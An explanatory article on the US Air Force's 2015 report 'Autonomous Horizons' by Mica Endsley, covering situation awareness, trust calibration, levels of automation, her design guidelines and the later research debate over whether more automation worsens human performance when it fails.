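# Autonomous Horizons: the US Air Force's 2015 report on teaming people with autonomous systems

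## Before 2015: why the Air Force asked how people work with automation

The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015) is an advisory report on how airmen should work with machines that act partly or wholly on their own. Mica Endsley wrote it as the service's Chief Scientist, who advises its leaders on science and technology. The volume, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, was the first of three she planned. The second was to cover machine intelligence, and the third cyber security, communications links and software testing. Endsley argued that autonomous systems would need human partners for the foreseeable future, and that the Air Force would get the benefits it hoped for only if those people understood what the systems were doing and knew how far to trust them.

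The report did not set policy, because the Office of the Chief Scientist advises the Air Force but does not decide its official positions, according to the notice inside the cover. Endsley signed the foreword on 1 June 2015 and had left office by the time the Air Force released the report on 22 June. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Releases Vision for Development of Autonomous Systems* (2015), a repost of the official announcement, calls her the "former chief scientist". Her successor, Greg Zacharias, credited her as the author that November in testimony to Congress for the U.S. Air Force (2015).

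Endsley, an engineer, had spent most of her career on situation awareness, meaning how well someone operating a complicated system understands what is going on. Most of the field uses her definition of the term. Several of the experiments behind the report were also hers.

### What prompted the report

In 2010 Werner Dahm, an earlier Air Force chief scientist, named autonomy in *Technology Horizons* as one of the service's largest opportunities, and warned that the obstacle was certification. Nobody had a method for showing that a highly adaptive system would behave properly in every situation it might meet, and Dahm called for research into ways of establishing trust in such systems. Engineers usually test software by checking that it meets each requirement, but an adaptive system can enter too many combinations of states for that to work. The problem was still unsolved when Endsley wrote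 *Autonomous Horizons*.

In 2014 the Air Force published a thirty-year strategy, *America's Air Force: A Call to the Future*, which treated autonomy as a source of strategic advantage. The Air Force Research Laboratory already had an autonomy programme, and in April of that year Overholt and Kearns (2014) presented its goals. These included effective teaming between people and machines, coordinated teams of machines, operations in contested environments and safe behaviour in unanticipated ones.

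The Air Force hoped autonomy would improve speed, range, staffing and resilience. A cyber attack can unfold in milliseconds, too fast for any human defender. Satellites took much labour to control by hand, and a network that could reconfigure itself might survive an attack. Pilots on the ground flew most remotely piloted aircraft manually or fed them waypoints, so jamming the radio link could end the mission. Before the report's release, Endsley told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Autonomous Horizons*) that letting such aircraft carry on after losing the link was a nearer-term need than unmanned escorts, which would carry extra weapons for a human flight leader to aim and were five to ten years away.

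Reducing staff through automation means that each remaining person has to supervise more machinery and do less of the work directly. Psychologists had been studying what happens to people in that position since the 1960s, which is why a specialist in human performance took up the subject.

### The main terms, in one cockpit

In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg during a non-precision approach, an approach with no radio beam to guide the aircraft down to the runway. In slides from 2000 for her consulting company, SA Technologies, Endsley listed a possible cause: the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The same knob set either value, depending on the mode the crew had selected. At a typical approach speed of 150 knots, an aircraft on a 3.3-degree path descends a little under 900 feet per minute, so the error would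 have made the descent nearly four times as steep.

If this is what happened, the autopilot held the descent it was set to hold. That is *automation*, software or machinery that performs the specific actions it was designed for, with little or no human involvement. *Autonomy*, as Endsley used the word, is "well-designed and highly capable automation" that can pursue a goal in situations its designers did not fully anticipate. A more autonomous aircraft would have had the goal of reaching the runway, and would have rejected a descent into a hillside even if no programmer had foreseen that particular slip. Autonomy is also separate from remote control, since a remote pilot may fly a drone through every turn, and a crewed jet may have functions that run entirely by themselves.

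Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. For the crew at Strasbourg, level 1, perception, meant seeing the number and the mode indicator. Level 2, comprehension, meant realising that the number stood for feet per minute and that the aircraft was descending much too fast. Level 3, projection, meant working out that it would hit the ground before reaching the airport. A crew can see a correct display clearly and still lack comprehension and projection.

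*Calibrated trust*, which Endsley also called informed trust, matches how well a system performs a given task in a given situation. A crew should place a lot of trust in an autopilot of this kind to hold a descent, but none in it to judge whether the descent is sensible. The crew trusts it too much if they rely on it for that judgment, and too little if they refuse to use it at all.

### Five problems

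Endsley drew on about four decades of research, much of it on aircraft, to identify five problems that she expected to recur in autonomous systems: brittle software, loss of situation awareness, added mental work, decision aids that slow or mislead the people using them, and too much or too little trust.

Brittle software works well in the situations its designers foresaw but fails in others. One reason is that a program may detect an object but be unable to tell what it is or how it affects the mission. Endsley expected better software to reduce but not eliminate the need for human intervention, because more complicated hardware has more ways to break, more complicated software has more bugs, and an enemy will look for situations the designers never considered. The added complexity also makes the system harder to understand and predict for the person who must step in.

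That person may be badly placed to step in, because people who oversee automation are slow to detect that something has gone wrong, and then slow to diagnose it and take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and Endsley traced it to a loss of situation awareness with three causes. The first is poor feedback. For instance, an autopilot that steadily corrects for a failing engine also hides the failure from the pilot until it can correct no further. The second is a decline in vigilance, which can begin after as little as 30 minutes of watching. The third is the shift from active to passive processing. People build up an understanding of a situation as they work out a decision, but have much less reason to do so when they only check a machine's decision.

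Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They varied how much control the operator kept, from doing the task by hand, to using a system that only made recommendations, to using one that decided and acted alone. Then the expert system failed. Operators with poorer situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. They still took in the data but understood it less well. Passive processing can't be observed directly, but Endsley and Kiris inferred from the pattern of results that it was the most likely cause.

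Hancock's *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reported a similar result in a more realistic setting. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulator in which they tracked, monitored and attacked targets. The computer did none, part or all of the targeting, while the pilots always did the monitoring. They responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer did part of the targeting than when it did all of it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people monitor better when they have less other work, since full automation should have left the pilots more attention for monitoring.

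Pilots can also lose track of automation while paying full attention to it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with complex systems, wrote the standard paper on this in 1995 and took part of its title from a pilot's complaint, "How in the world did I ever get into that mode". A mode error is an action that is wrong in the system's current mode but would be right in another, as with the knob at Strasbourg. Endsley also cited research showing that even highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their flight computers.

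Automation also often fails to reduce workload. It replaces manual tasks, which an observer can see and count, with mental ones such as working out what the computer is doing and why. Endsley cited Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 psychology paper "Ironies of automation", which observed that cockpit automation tends to add work during take-off and landing, when pilots are already busy, and to remove it in cruise, when they have little to do. Bainbridge argued more broadly that designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate them still leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. She added that the operator must then take over in an emergency with skills that have faded from lack of practice. Endsley similarly warned against leaving airmen a disjointed set of leftover tasks.

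Decision aids recommend, rank or criticise options while a person decides. The person has to weigh this advice along with their own reading of the situation, which takes time. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes that drifted towards the centre of a screen, with ten different divisions of labour between student and computer. Students dealt with fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated strategies than when they devised their own and the computer only helped to carry them out.

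Bad advice can also lead people towards a bad decision. The most detailed evidence Endsley cited for this came from Layton, Smith and McCoy's *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994). They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute aircraft around storms. Ten pilots sketched routes on a map while the computer worked out fuel, arrival times and altitudes. Ten more could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as each case opened. Every pilot worked through the same four cases.

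In the third case, the program made a poor suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain and routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that might well have merged.

| Version of the system | Chose the computer's northern route, case 1 (a reasonable suggestion) | Chose the computer's eastern route, case 3 (a poor suggestion) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
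| Sketching, with computer routes on request | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Sketching, with an automatic suggestion | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The alarming figures for the third case, with which the paper closes, could easily be due to chance. The groups are small, and Layton and colleagues gave no significance test. An exact test of four in ten against one in ten gives a p-value of about 0.30. The first case is firmer evidence that the aid changed what pilots did, because the difference there was statistically significant. Six of the ten sketchers steered wider of the storm, and several of them wondered aloud whether the forecast was wrong, while pilots who received a ready-made route mostly looked it over and accepted it. The computer's help also had benefits. In the second case, four of the sketchers turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and only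 one of the other 20 pilots did so.

In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion explored other directions in detail, so those who took the bad route were not simply following the computer. Some found the better western route, rejected it because of a stretch of moderate turbulence near the end, and took the computer's route instead. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for this.

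In *Autonomous Horizons*, Endsley cited the same study for a stronger claim, that systems which criticise a person's plan work much better than systems which propose one, and eliminate the bias. The study does not support this, because none of the three versions it tested criticised a plan. The sketching version came closest, since the computer responded to the pilot's proposal, but only with figures such as fuel and time. Even with that version, one pilot chose the dangerous route, and another flew all the way round the storm, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The paper mentions a function to warn pilots of risky routes only as a proposal for future designs. The reasoning behind Endsley's claim is still plausible, since a comment that arrives after a person has made a plan cannot have shaped that plan.

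The last problem, badly calibrated trust, has causes in the system, the person and the situation. Trust depends on how reliable and predictable the system is and how recently it failed. People lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. People who doubt their own ability at a task have more reason to hand it over, and some people trust machines more readily than others do. Time pressure and competing tasks also matter, because an operator may rely on a system for lack of time to check it. John Lee and Katrina See, whose 2004 review is the usual reference on the subject, distinguished calibration from specificity, which is whether a person's trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the machine as a whole. Endsley's informed trust requires both good calibration and specificity.

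Good performance can lead operators to trust automation too much. Kaber and Endsley noted that complacency usually appears with highly reliable automation, because operators have seen it work so often. Endsley built on this point in 2017 with her "automation conundrum". She also expected autonomy to make trust harder to judge, because airmen were used to deciding separately how far to believe a report, a colleague and a tool, and an autonomous system might be all three at once.

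### The limits of the evidence in 2015

Much of this research came from laboratories and civil aviation. The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment worked in ten-minute trials, and the pilots in the flight-planning study had about an hour and a half of training beforehand. Such studies can show that a design affects attention and choice, but they reveal much less about an operator who has worked with one system for two years, learned how it behaves and practised for its failures. Accident records cover real crews and consequences, but they are a poor guide to how often automation harms awareness because they leave out flights where automation prevented an accident.

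In combat, unlike in airline flying, an enemy may deliberately target a system's weaknesses, for example by jamming a sensor or feeding it false data. A system that an airman has come to trust over months can then become unreliable within a minute, with no outward sign. Endsley recognised this danger, but the experiments described here did not include an adversary.

The largest gap was in the machines studied, which were autopilots, expert systems and route planners that followed fixed rules. Endsley extrapolated from these studies when she anticipated "similar issues" as systems became more capable. That was reasonable for software that still failed occasionally and handed control back to a person. It was less certain for systems that learn, because their behaviour might change after the operator had finished training on them. Such systems might also be robust enough to need human intervention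 far less often, and the research could not settle whether that would make people safer or only less prepared.

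## June 2015: what the report proposed

To address the five problems, Endsley proposed designing the person and the machine as one team and letting work move between them, which she called *flexible autonomy*. The system takes control of a function, a subsystem or a whole vehicle when it can do the job well, and the airman takes control back when circumstances change. She argued that even a very capable system would still need someone to give it orders, judge whether it had succeeded and coordinate it with other forces.

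### Four functions and six levels

In the U.S. Air Force report, Endsley divided a task into four functions that a system might take over: carrying out actions, monitoring the situation and combining the data, generating options, and choosing between them. The more of this work the system does, the higher its level of autonomy. She described six common levels.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
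|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Nothing | Everything |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out tasks, as a flight computer or guided weapon does | Makes every decision |
| Situation awareness support | Combines data into information relevant to the person's goals | Interprets it and decides |
| Decision aiding | Lists options and rates or ranks them | Chooses |
| Supervisory control | Takes in information, decides and acts | Sets goals and intervenes if needed |
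| Full autonomy | Controls the whole task | Nothing, and cannot intervene |

The levels apply to each task separately. An aircraft might navigate under supervisory control while its pilot picks targets with a decision aid, and either arrangement could change during the flight.

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, had already told the Pentagon in 2012 to abandon such scales. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* argued that levels drew designers' attention to the computer and away from the work it shares with its operator. Levels also suggested that a vehicle stays at one setting for a whole mission, when in practice a person may be closely involved in one task while the computer handles another. The board attributed the use of levels to a misreading of Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who had devised his scale to describe who was doing what at a given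 moment. It said military planners had treated the scale as a series of stages for machines to advance through, and that the resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff to compensate.

Autonomous Horizons proposed that designers decide explicitly which mental tasks to give the computer and which to give the person. This division could vary with the phase of the mission and with the user, since a pilot and a mission commander need different help. The report also proposed that designers state what each improvement would make worse. For example, a plan optimised for expected conditions may adapt badly to unexpected ones.

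Endsley took her definition of automation from the committee's report but did not answer its objection to levels. Her levels avoid part of that objection because they apply to single tasks and can change from minute to minute. But a designer told to build "supervisory control" still learns what the computer will do and very little about what the operator will need to see. Her levels are therefore more useful for describing a system than for specifying one. The argument continued after 2015, and SA Technologies lists a 2018 paper by Endsley, "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design".

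### Help with information or help with decisions

Endsley preferred systems that help people gather information and carry out actions over ones that generate options or make decisions. The clearest evidence for this view came from an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, which *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) described in detail. Participants studied a map of a simulated battlefield, identified the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings, along with facts such as the distance between the units, and left the choice to the participant. Three others gave advice. One ranked every pairing, one listed the top three and one showed only the best. The advice was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

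Correct advice made decisions faster and more accurate, and the aid that named only the best pairing improved accuracy most. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three advisory aids but not with the plain list. It fell more at 80% reliability than at 60%, which Parasuraman and his co-authors attributed to over-reliance on an aid that was rarely wrong.

This does not make the plain list better on average. An aid that is right 80% of the time gives four good recommendations for every bad one. It reduces overall accuracy only if a bad recommendation does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. At 60% reliability, the threshold is one and a half times. The case for the plain list is strongest where one wrong choice could kill friendly troops, or where an enemy can cause more bad recommendations.

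Endsley relied on one of her own experiments for her claim about situation awareness. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, gave people a main control task and a secondary monitoring task. The computer helped with the main task at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and the researchers compared these conditions with fully manual and fully automated control. A thesis that appears to describe the same experiment, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, reports thirty participants and the best overall performance under "Batch Processing", in which the person plans and decides and the computer carries out the queued instructions.

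In the 2004 experiment, people performed the main task best with low-level automation, which fits Endsley's advice. Their situation awareness was higher at intermediate levels, but their performance did not improve and their workload did not fall. *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) says awareness was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or execution. Kaber worked on both studies, which makes this account of the result more credible. Endsley cited the 2004 experiment for the opposite claim, that people maintain awareness more easily when the system helps with information and execution.

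A small test by Perry and colleagues gives her some support. Eight people directed simulated air traffic, and they perceived the situation best when the computer helped them collect information. But their overall awareness was no worse with help on decisions than with other kinds of help, and they cleared fewer aircraft when the computer analysed the traffic and presented it in a table than with any other aid. These experiments give good reason to be careful with advice that may be wrong, but they do not show that help with decisions generally lowers awareness.

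### When the system takes over

Endsley listed five factors that should govern when an airman uses autonomy, and at what level:

- **Trust:** whether the system can do this task well in this situation.
- **Verification:** whether the airman can check its performance as it works.
- **Risk:** how much harm a mistake could do, and whether the airman can limit it, for instance by restricting the area of operation. Commanders may also accept more risk once fighting has begun than when they are trying to avoid provoking it.
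- **Need:** whether the task is too fast or too dangerous for people, or extends what they can do.
- **Partnership:** whether the system is easy to work with, understand and predict.

She did not say how to weigh these factors when they conflict. For example, a cyber attack that lasts milliseconds creates the greatest need for autonomy but leaves nobody time to verify it.

Endsley proposed that the airman should normally decide when to hand over control, because making that choice helps keep a person in the loop. She allowed the system to act without being asked if the airman was unconscious or out of contact, if there was no time to involve anyone, or if something as serious as a collision was imminent. Sensors that monitor a pilot's physiology might help the system recognise when to step in. Even when it acted unasked, she wanted it to show clearly what it was doing and the airman to have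 a manual override.

The override conflicts with her own scale. She defined full autonomy as allowing no intervention, so a system that needs an override is not fully autonomous. Yet her example of full autonomy was the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which acts without being asked in this kind of emergency. Her scale does not distinguish who starts an action from who can stop it. An override would be useless to an unconscious pilot and of little use against a missile seconds away. It would help most when an alert pilot could see that the system was reacting to a false alarm.

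For weapons, Endsley deferred to the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), since replaced by a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2012 text required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a drone with semi-autonomous weapons lost its communications link, it could attack only targets that an authorised person had already chosen. The same limit would apply to the future drones Endsley hoped for, which would keep operating after jamming. The directive also required controls that trained operators could readily understand, traceable feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

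Endsley called human decision-making about force "a fundamental requirement" under Department of Defense directives, but the 2012 directive allowed more autonomy than this suggests. It permitted weapons to select and attack targets under human supervision when defending crewed vehicles or bases against very fast or overwhelming attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. It also permitted autonomous systems to use non-lethal methods, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. It allowed other autonomous weapons if three senior officials approved them before formal development and again before fielding. The directive did not apply to cyberspace operations, so it did not limit the automatic cyber defences that Endsley gave as an example of systems acting alone.

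### Shared situation awareness

When a person and a system pass control back and forth, each has to keep track of what the other is doing. Endsley therefore wanted *shared situation awareness*, in which both have the same understanding of what they both need to know for their decisions, though not necessarily of everything else. Two people looking at the same displays can interpret them differently, and a person and a computer may not even have the same data.

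The system first needs its own understanding of the situation, so Endsley proposed software modelled on her theory of human awareness. The software would match the current situation against categories it had learned, each linked to stored plans. If nothing matched well, it would reason from models of the aircraft, the environment and people. Its goals would direct its search for information, and new information could change which goal took priority.

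Shared awareness has four uses in her scheme: keeping goals aligned, tracking who is responsible for each function, communicating decisions, and letting each side adjust its tasks to what the other has done. Her example of misaligned goals was a pilot who wants to go around (abandon the landing and climb away) while the automation is still trying to land. She gave this only a sentence, but we can work through the case using her list of what the two must share. Suppose the pilot has seen a truck on the runway that the aircraft's sensors have missed.

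| Level of awareness | What the pilot needs to learn from the system | What the system needs to learn from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | It is still trying to land, it controls the engines and flight path, and its sensors show a clear runway | The goal is now to go around, and there is a truck on the runway |
| Comprehension | Its descent will work against the pilot's attempt to climb, but it is able to fly the climb itself | The truck makes landing unsafe, and the pilot is too busy to fly the climb by hand |
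| Projection | It will reduce power within seconds unless its goal changes | The pilot plans to climb straight ahead and then make another approach |

Even after the pilot and the system share a goal, they must decide who will fly the climb and along what path. They must also coordinate their tasks, so that the wheels come up only once the aircraft is climbing. A pilot close to the ground has no time to explain all this. The pilot could communicate the new goal by pressing one button, but the system would have to infer most of the rest. Endsley did not say which information matters most when there are only seconds to exchange it.

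### The guidelines

Endsley set out nine guidelines for interfaces and six for trust. The first was to automate only where necessary, and at the lowest level that meets the mission's needs. If an operator has too much to do, designers should start by improving the displays and controls, which may solve the problem without automation. Autonomy is expensive to develop and can cause the problems she wanted to solve. She encouraged designers to automate routine tasks and the integration of information, but urged caution about software that generates options or makes decisions.

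Two other guidelines aim to keep people in the loop. Airmen should actively control the autonomy, and designers should avoid letting them queue up many tasks in advance, because people who set up a long sequence tend to lose track of it. This complicates another of her ideas, *control granularity*, or how detailed the airman's instructions must be. An airman might program every step, pick a ready-made sequence from a "playbook", or just state a goal. Broader instructions mean less work but also less involvement, so she wanted extra measures to keep the airman informed.

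Involving a person at every step conflicts with the savings in time and staff that the U.S. Air Force hoped for, because that person cannot supervise many vehicles or react in milliseconds. The 2004 experiment showed this trade-off when people did better on the second task if the computer ran the main task for more of the time. Endsley would reply that high automation does not save staff if people must keep stepping in when it fails, and the experience that the Defense Science Board described supports her. But her guideline allows as much automation as the mission requires, and she offered no method for working out how much that is. If the mission is for one airman to control ten aircraft, the minimum level of automation may be quite high.

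Several guidelines aim to help airmen understand what a system is doing. The most important is transparency, which means the interface should show the system's current goals and assumptions, its present and planned actions, and how much confidence its data and algorithms deserve. An airman could then judge whether the system was receiving good data, whether it was in a situation it could handle, and whether its actions would achieve the mission. Designers should also use as few modes as possible, make the current mode obvious, and keep terms, layout and behaviour consistent. Displays should let the airman move between an overview and the details.

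Endsley also wanted systems to break down problems in roughly the way people do, and to explain their reasoning concisely in words or pictures. She recognised that this might reduce performance. Simple rules are easy to explain but often slow and brittle, while a deep neural network, which learns from examples, may be fast and adaptive but hard to explain. She told designers to weigh transparency against performance, but also wrote that the system "must" be able to explain its reasoning. Taken literally, that would rule out a high-performing network whose conclusions nobody could explain.

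To limit the damage from bad advice, Autonomous Horizons favoured decision aids that criticise a person's plan, help the person consider alternatives, or integrate information. It also warned against software that directs attention to part of a scene, unless the software is highly reliable, because people struggle to make up for what it misses.

The remaining guidelines concern trust. A system should not seem too human, because a lifelike face, gestures or a "glib conversational interface" can lead people to overestimate what it can do. Endsley still wanted airmen to be able to give high-level instructions in ordinary language.

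The system should also assess its own health. Besides checking for corrupted files, it should track how old and reliable its information is, monitor its communications and software, and look for contradictory commands, signs of a cyber attack and situations that break its designers' assumptions. These checks would reduce the risk that a trusted system becomes unreliable without any outward sign, but they cannot remove it, because the monitor is also software and may miss a failure that nobody foresaw. An enemy who feeds the system false but consistent data might deceive the monitor too.

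Finally, airmen and systems should train together, in normal conditions and in situations that the system handles badly. The airman would learn the system's limits and what behaviour suggests that it is approaching them. If the system could assess its human partner, it might also learn what to expect from that person.

Remote pilots cannot feel or hear their drones, and their commands may take two seconds or more to have an effect. For drone control stations, Endsley also recommended displays that predict the aircraft's movement, cues through senses other than sight, and real-time assessments of how far to trust the autonomy.

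### Systems that learn

Endsley saw a strong case for learning systems because designers would not have to anticipate every combination of events and specify a response to each. But even the developers might not fully understand how such a system would behave. Researchers could extract rules that approximated a neural network's behaviour, but those rules might omit some of its complexity.

A second difficulty, which Dahm had raised in 2010, was how to certify such a system. Endsley had no method for this either, but she wanted validation to cover how well a system worked with people and whether its performance declined gradually when problems arose.

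If systems keep learning after they enter service, two copies of the same software could learn different lessons on different missions, so an airman who had learned when to trust one copy could be wrong about the other. Sharing lessons between copies would make them more alike, but someone would have to decide which lessons were sound and whether they applied elsewhere. The Air Force could instead stop the learning before the system entered service. Every copy would then behave alike, but Endsley pointed out that the system might become brittle again because it could no longer adapt to a changing world.

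## 2016 to 2026: how the report's claims have stood up to research

Endsley restated her argument for an academic audience in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), where she described an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully when they have to. The 2015 report had listed brittle software and inattentive overseers as separate problems, but the conundrum connects them, because fixing the first makes the second worse.

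In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley (2018) summarised how reliable systems lead to the out-of-the-loop problem when they meet something they can't handle. Operators trust a system that rarely fails, so they watch it less and spend more attention on other tasks. They are also less involved because they check decisions instead of making them. Under her model, designers can reduce the problem by building an interface that makes the system's state and limits obvious, or by changing how the work is divided so that the person stays more involved.

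Endsley used self-driving cars as an example. In California, Google's test cars (later Waymo's) drove 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015, meaning each time the software stopped driving and a person took over. In 2017 they drove 5,596. At those rates, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have had about ten disengagements in 2015 and about two in 2017. Two a year is too few to keep a driver alert, but the driver would still have to be ready for them.

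The link between automation and attention is less consistent than the model implies. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) described the research on partly automated cars as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, but results conflicted on whether drivers' mental workload differed from that in ordinary driving.

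Even if the conundrum is real, more reliable automation may be safer overall. For example, if a system fails once every 100 hours and its operator misses one failure in ten, the operator misses one failure per 1,000 hours. If a more reliable system fails once every 1,000 hours and its less attentive operator misses half of the failures, the operator misses one per 2,000 hours, which is half the rate. In war, however, an enemy can push the failure rate back up. If jamming makes the more reliable system fail once every 100 hours before its operator has adjusted, the operator will miss five failures per 1,000 hours.

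Some automation largely avoids the conundrum because it doesn't rely on a person to take over. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system leaves the pilot flying until a crash is imminent, then rolls the aircraft level, pulls up and returns control. The pilot can override it but doesn't have to watch it for hours. Pilots show trust in it mostly by leaving it switched on and letting it finish.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

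Researchers call a broader version of this idea the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It predicts that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues based their case for the effect on their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" in the title). The degree rises as the computer does more of the work at any stage of a task, or takes over later stages such as choosing and acting.

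Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by each outcome. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated the correlation between the automation ranking and each outcome ranking. A correlation of 1 means that the outcome consistently rose as automation increased, and −1 means that it consistently fell.

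| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit is much better established than the harm. The team used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-tailed tests, neither the drop in manual performance nor the drop in awareness would have been significant at the 5% level.

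The harm seemed greatest when the computer went from analysing information to choosing actions. In experiments that included this change, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This supports Endsley's preference for systems that help with information over those that help with decisions, but the figure comes from only two experiments, both by members of the same team.

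Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that these results applied to experienced professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of these used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. They found little sign of the trade-off in the pooled results for these four.

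That is weak evidence that the trade-off is absent. One of the military studies had six participants, and the other had three in each condition. The meta-analysis also counted only complete breakdowns as failures, so its figures left out how the airline pilots performed when their aid was faulty. Its authors had cited the airline pilot study as an example of the trade-off.

### The nuclear simulator

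*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect using data from licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. The data came from an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, date the experiment to 2002. Its designers had not planned it to test the lumberjack effect.

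Eight three-person crews worked through four scenarios. In one they followed the plant's procedures by hand, and in the others a computerised procedure system gave them increasing amounts of help. Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system, during which one valve stuck open. A disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the same fault back. The crew had to close a second valve quickly to stop the plant from losing coolant.

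Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The effect was large: automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness that other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.30). Automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well or quickly crews dealt with the fault. But operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and worse cooperation with the system as automation increased.

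Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these ratings too easily. They also objected that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, and that the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. Their most serious objection was to how the experiment measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements were, and the researchers scored how closely these ratings agreed with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

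Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%, which is a good answer to the complaint about sample size, but only for effects at least as large as the one they assumed.

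An experiment by Tao on emergency procedures for nuclear plants had the opposite result for awareness, so the findings conflict even within one industry and one type of task. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures, and found that more automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered operators' awareness.

The kind of automation may explain some of this. When the valve stuck at Halden, the procedure system could not move to its next step. Stopping at a fault draws attention to it, whereas an autopilot that compensates for a failing engine hides the fault. The Halden result is therefore good evidence that automating a procedure need not harm an experienced crew, but it provides little evidence about automation that keeps operating through a failure. Researchers still dispute whether more automation makes failures worse for professionals, and the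 two small military studies cannot settle the question.

Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether levels of automation are meaningful in a real plant. They reanalysed a 1998 experiment in which three experts had classified six scenarios as having high or low automation. They tried to reproduce the experts' classification from how often and for how long the plant's automatic devices had acted. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

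Jamieson and Skraaning quoted a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written rigid levels of automation into their policies and later removed them. Pilots turn on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately and in many combinations, which don't form a single scale. With Endsley's task-by-task levels, designers still have to decide what counts as one task.

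### The 2024 exchange

The argument resumed in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. They used three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often defined failure too narrowly. In a typical experiment, an automated aid suddenly stops working or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason. Real failures often start elsewhere in the system, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where flight-control software acted on false data from a sensor.

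An enemy would try to cause failures of that kind, and researchers have rarely studied them. A review of 164 driving studies, done for the exchange, found only two experiments in which the failure came from the wider system around the automation.

Endsley, one of the contributors, defended the lumberjack effect. Unlike Wickens and his co-authors, she accepted that a stuck valve was a fair test, but she agreed with their other objections. She added that a stuck valve could hardly have surprised the crews after the first scenario, and she thought they had no competing tasks to draw their attention away. More broadly, she argued that automation only makes it more likely that people will be out of the loop, so a few studies that find no harm do not refute the effect. As evidence from real operations, she cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classed 58%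 of them as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had dealt with several developing problems at once. Some crews never found the right response to the valve, so the fault had not become routine. They also argued that the lumberjack model makes a universal prediction, and that its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or change the model.

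Endsley's version is more believable than a universal law, but it is harder to test unless someone specifies how much risk automation adds, and researchers can't calculate that from a list of accidents.

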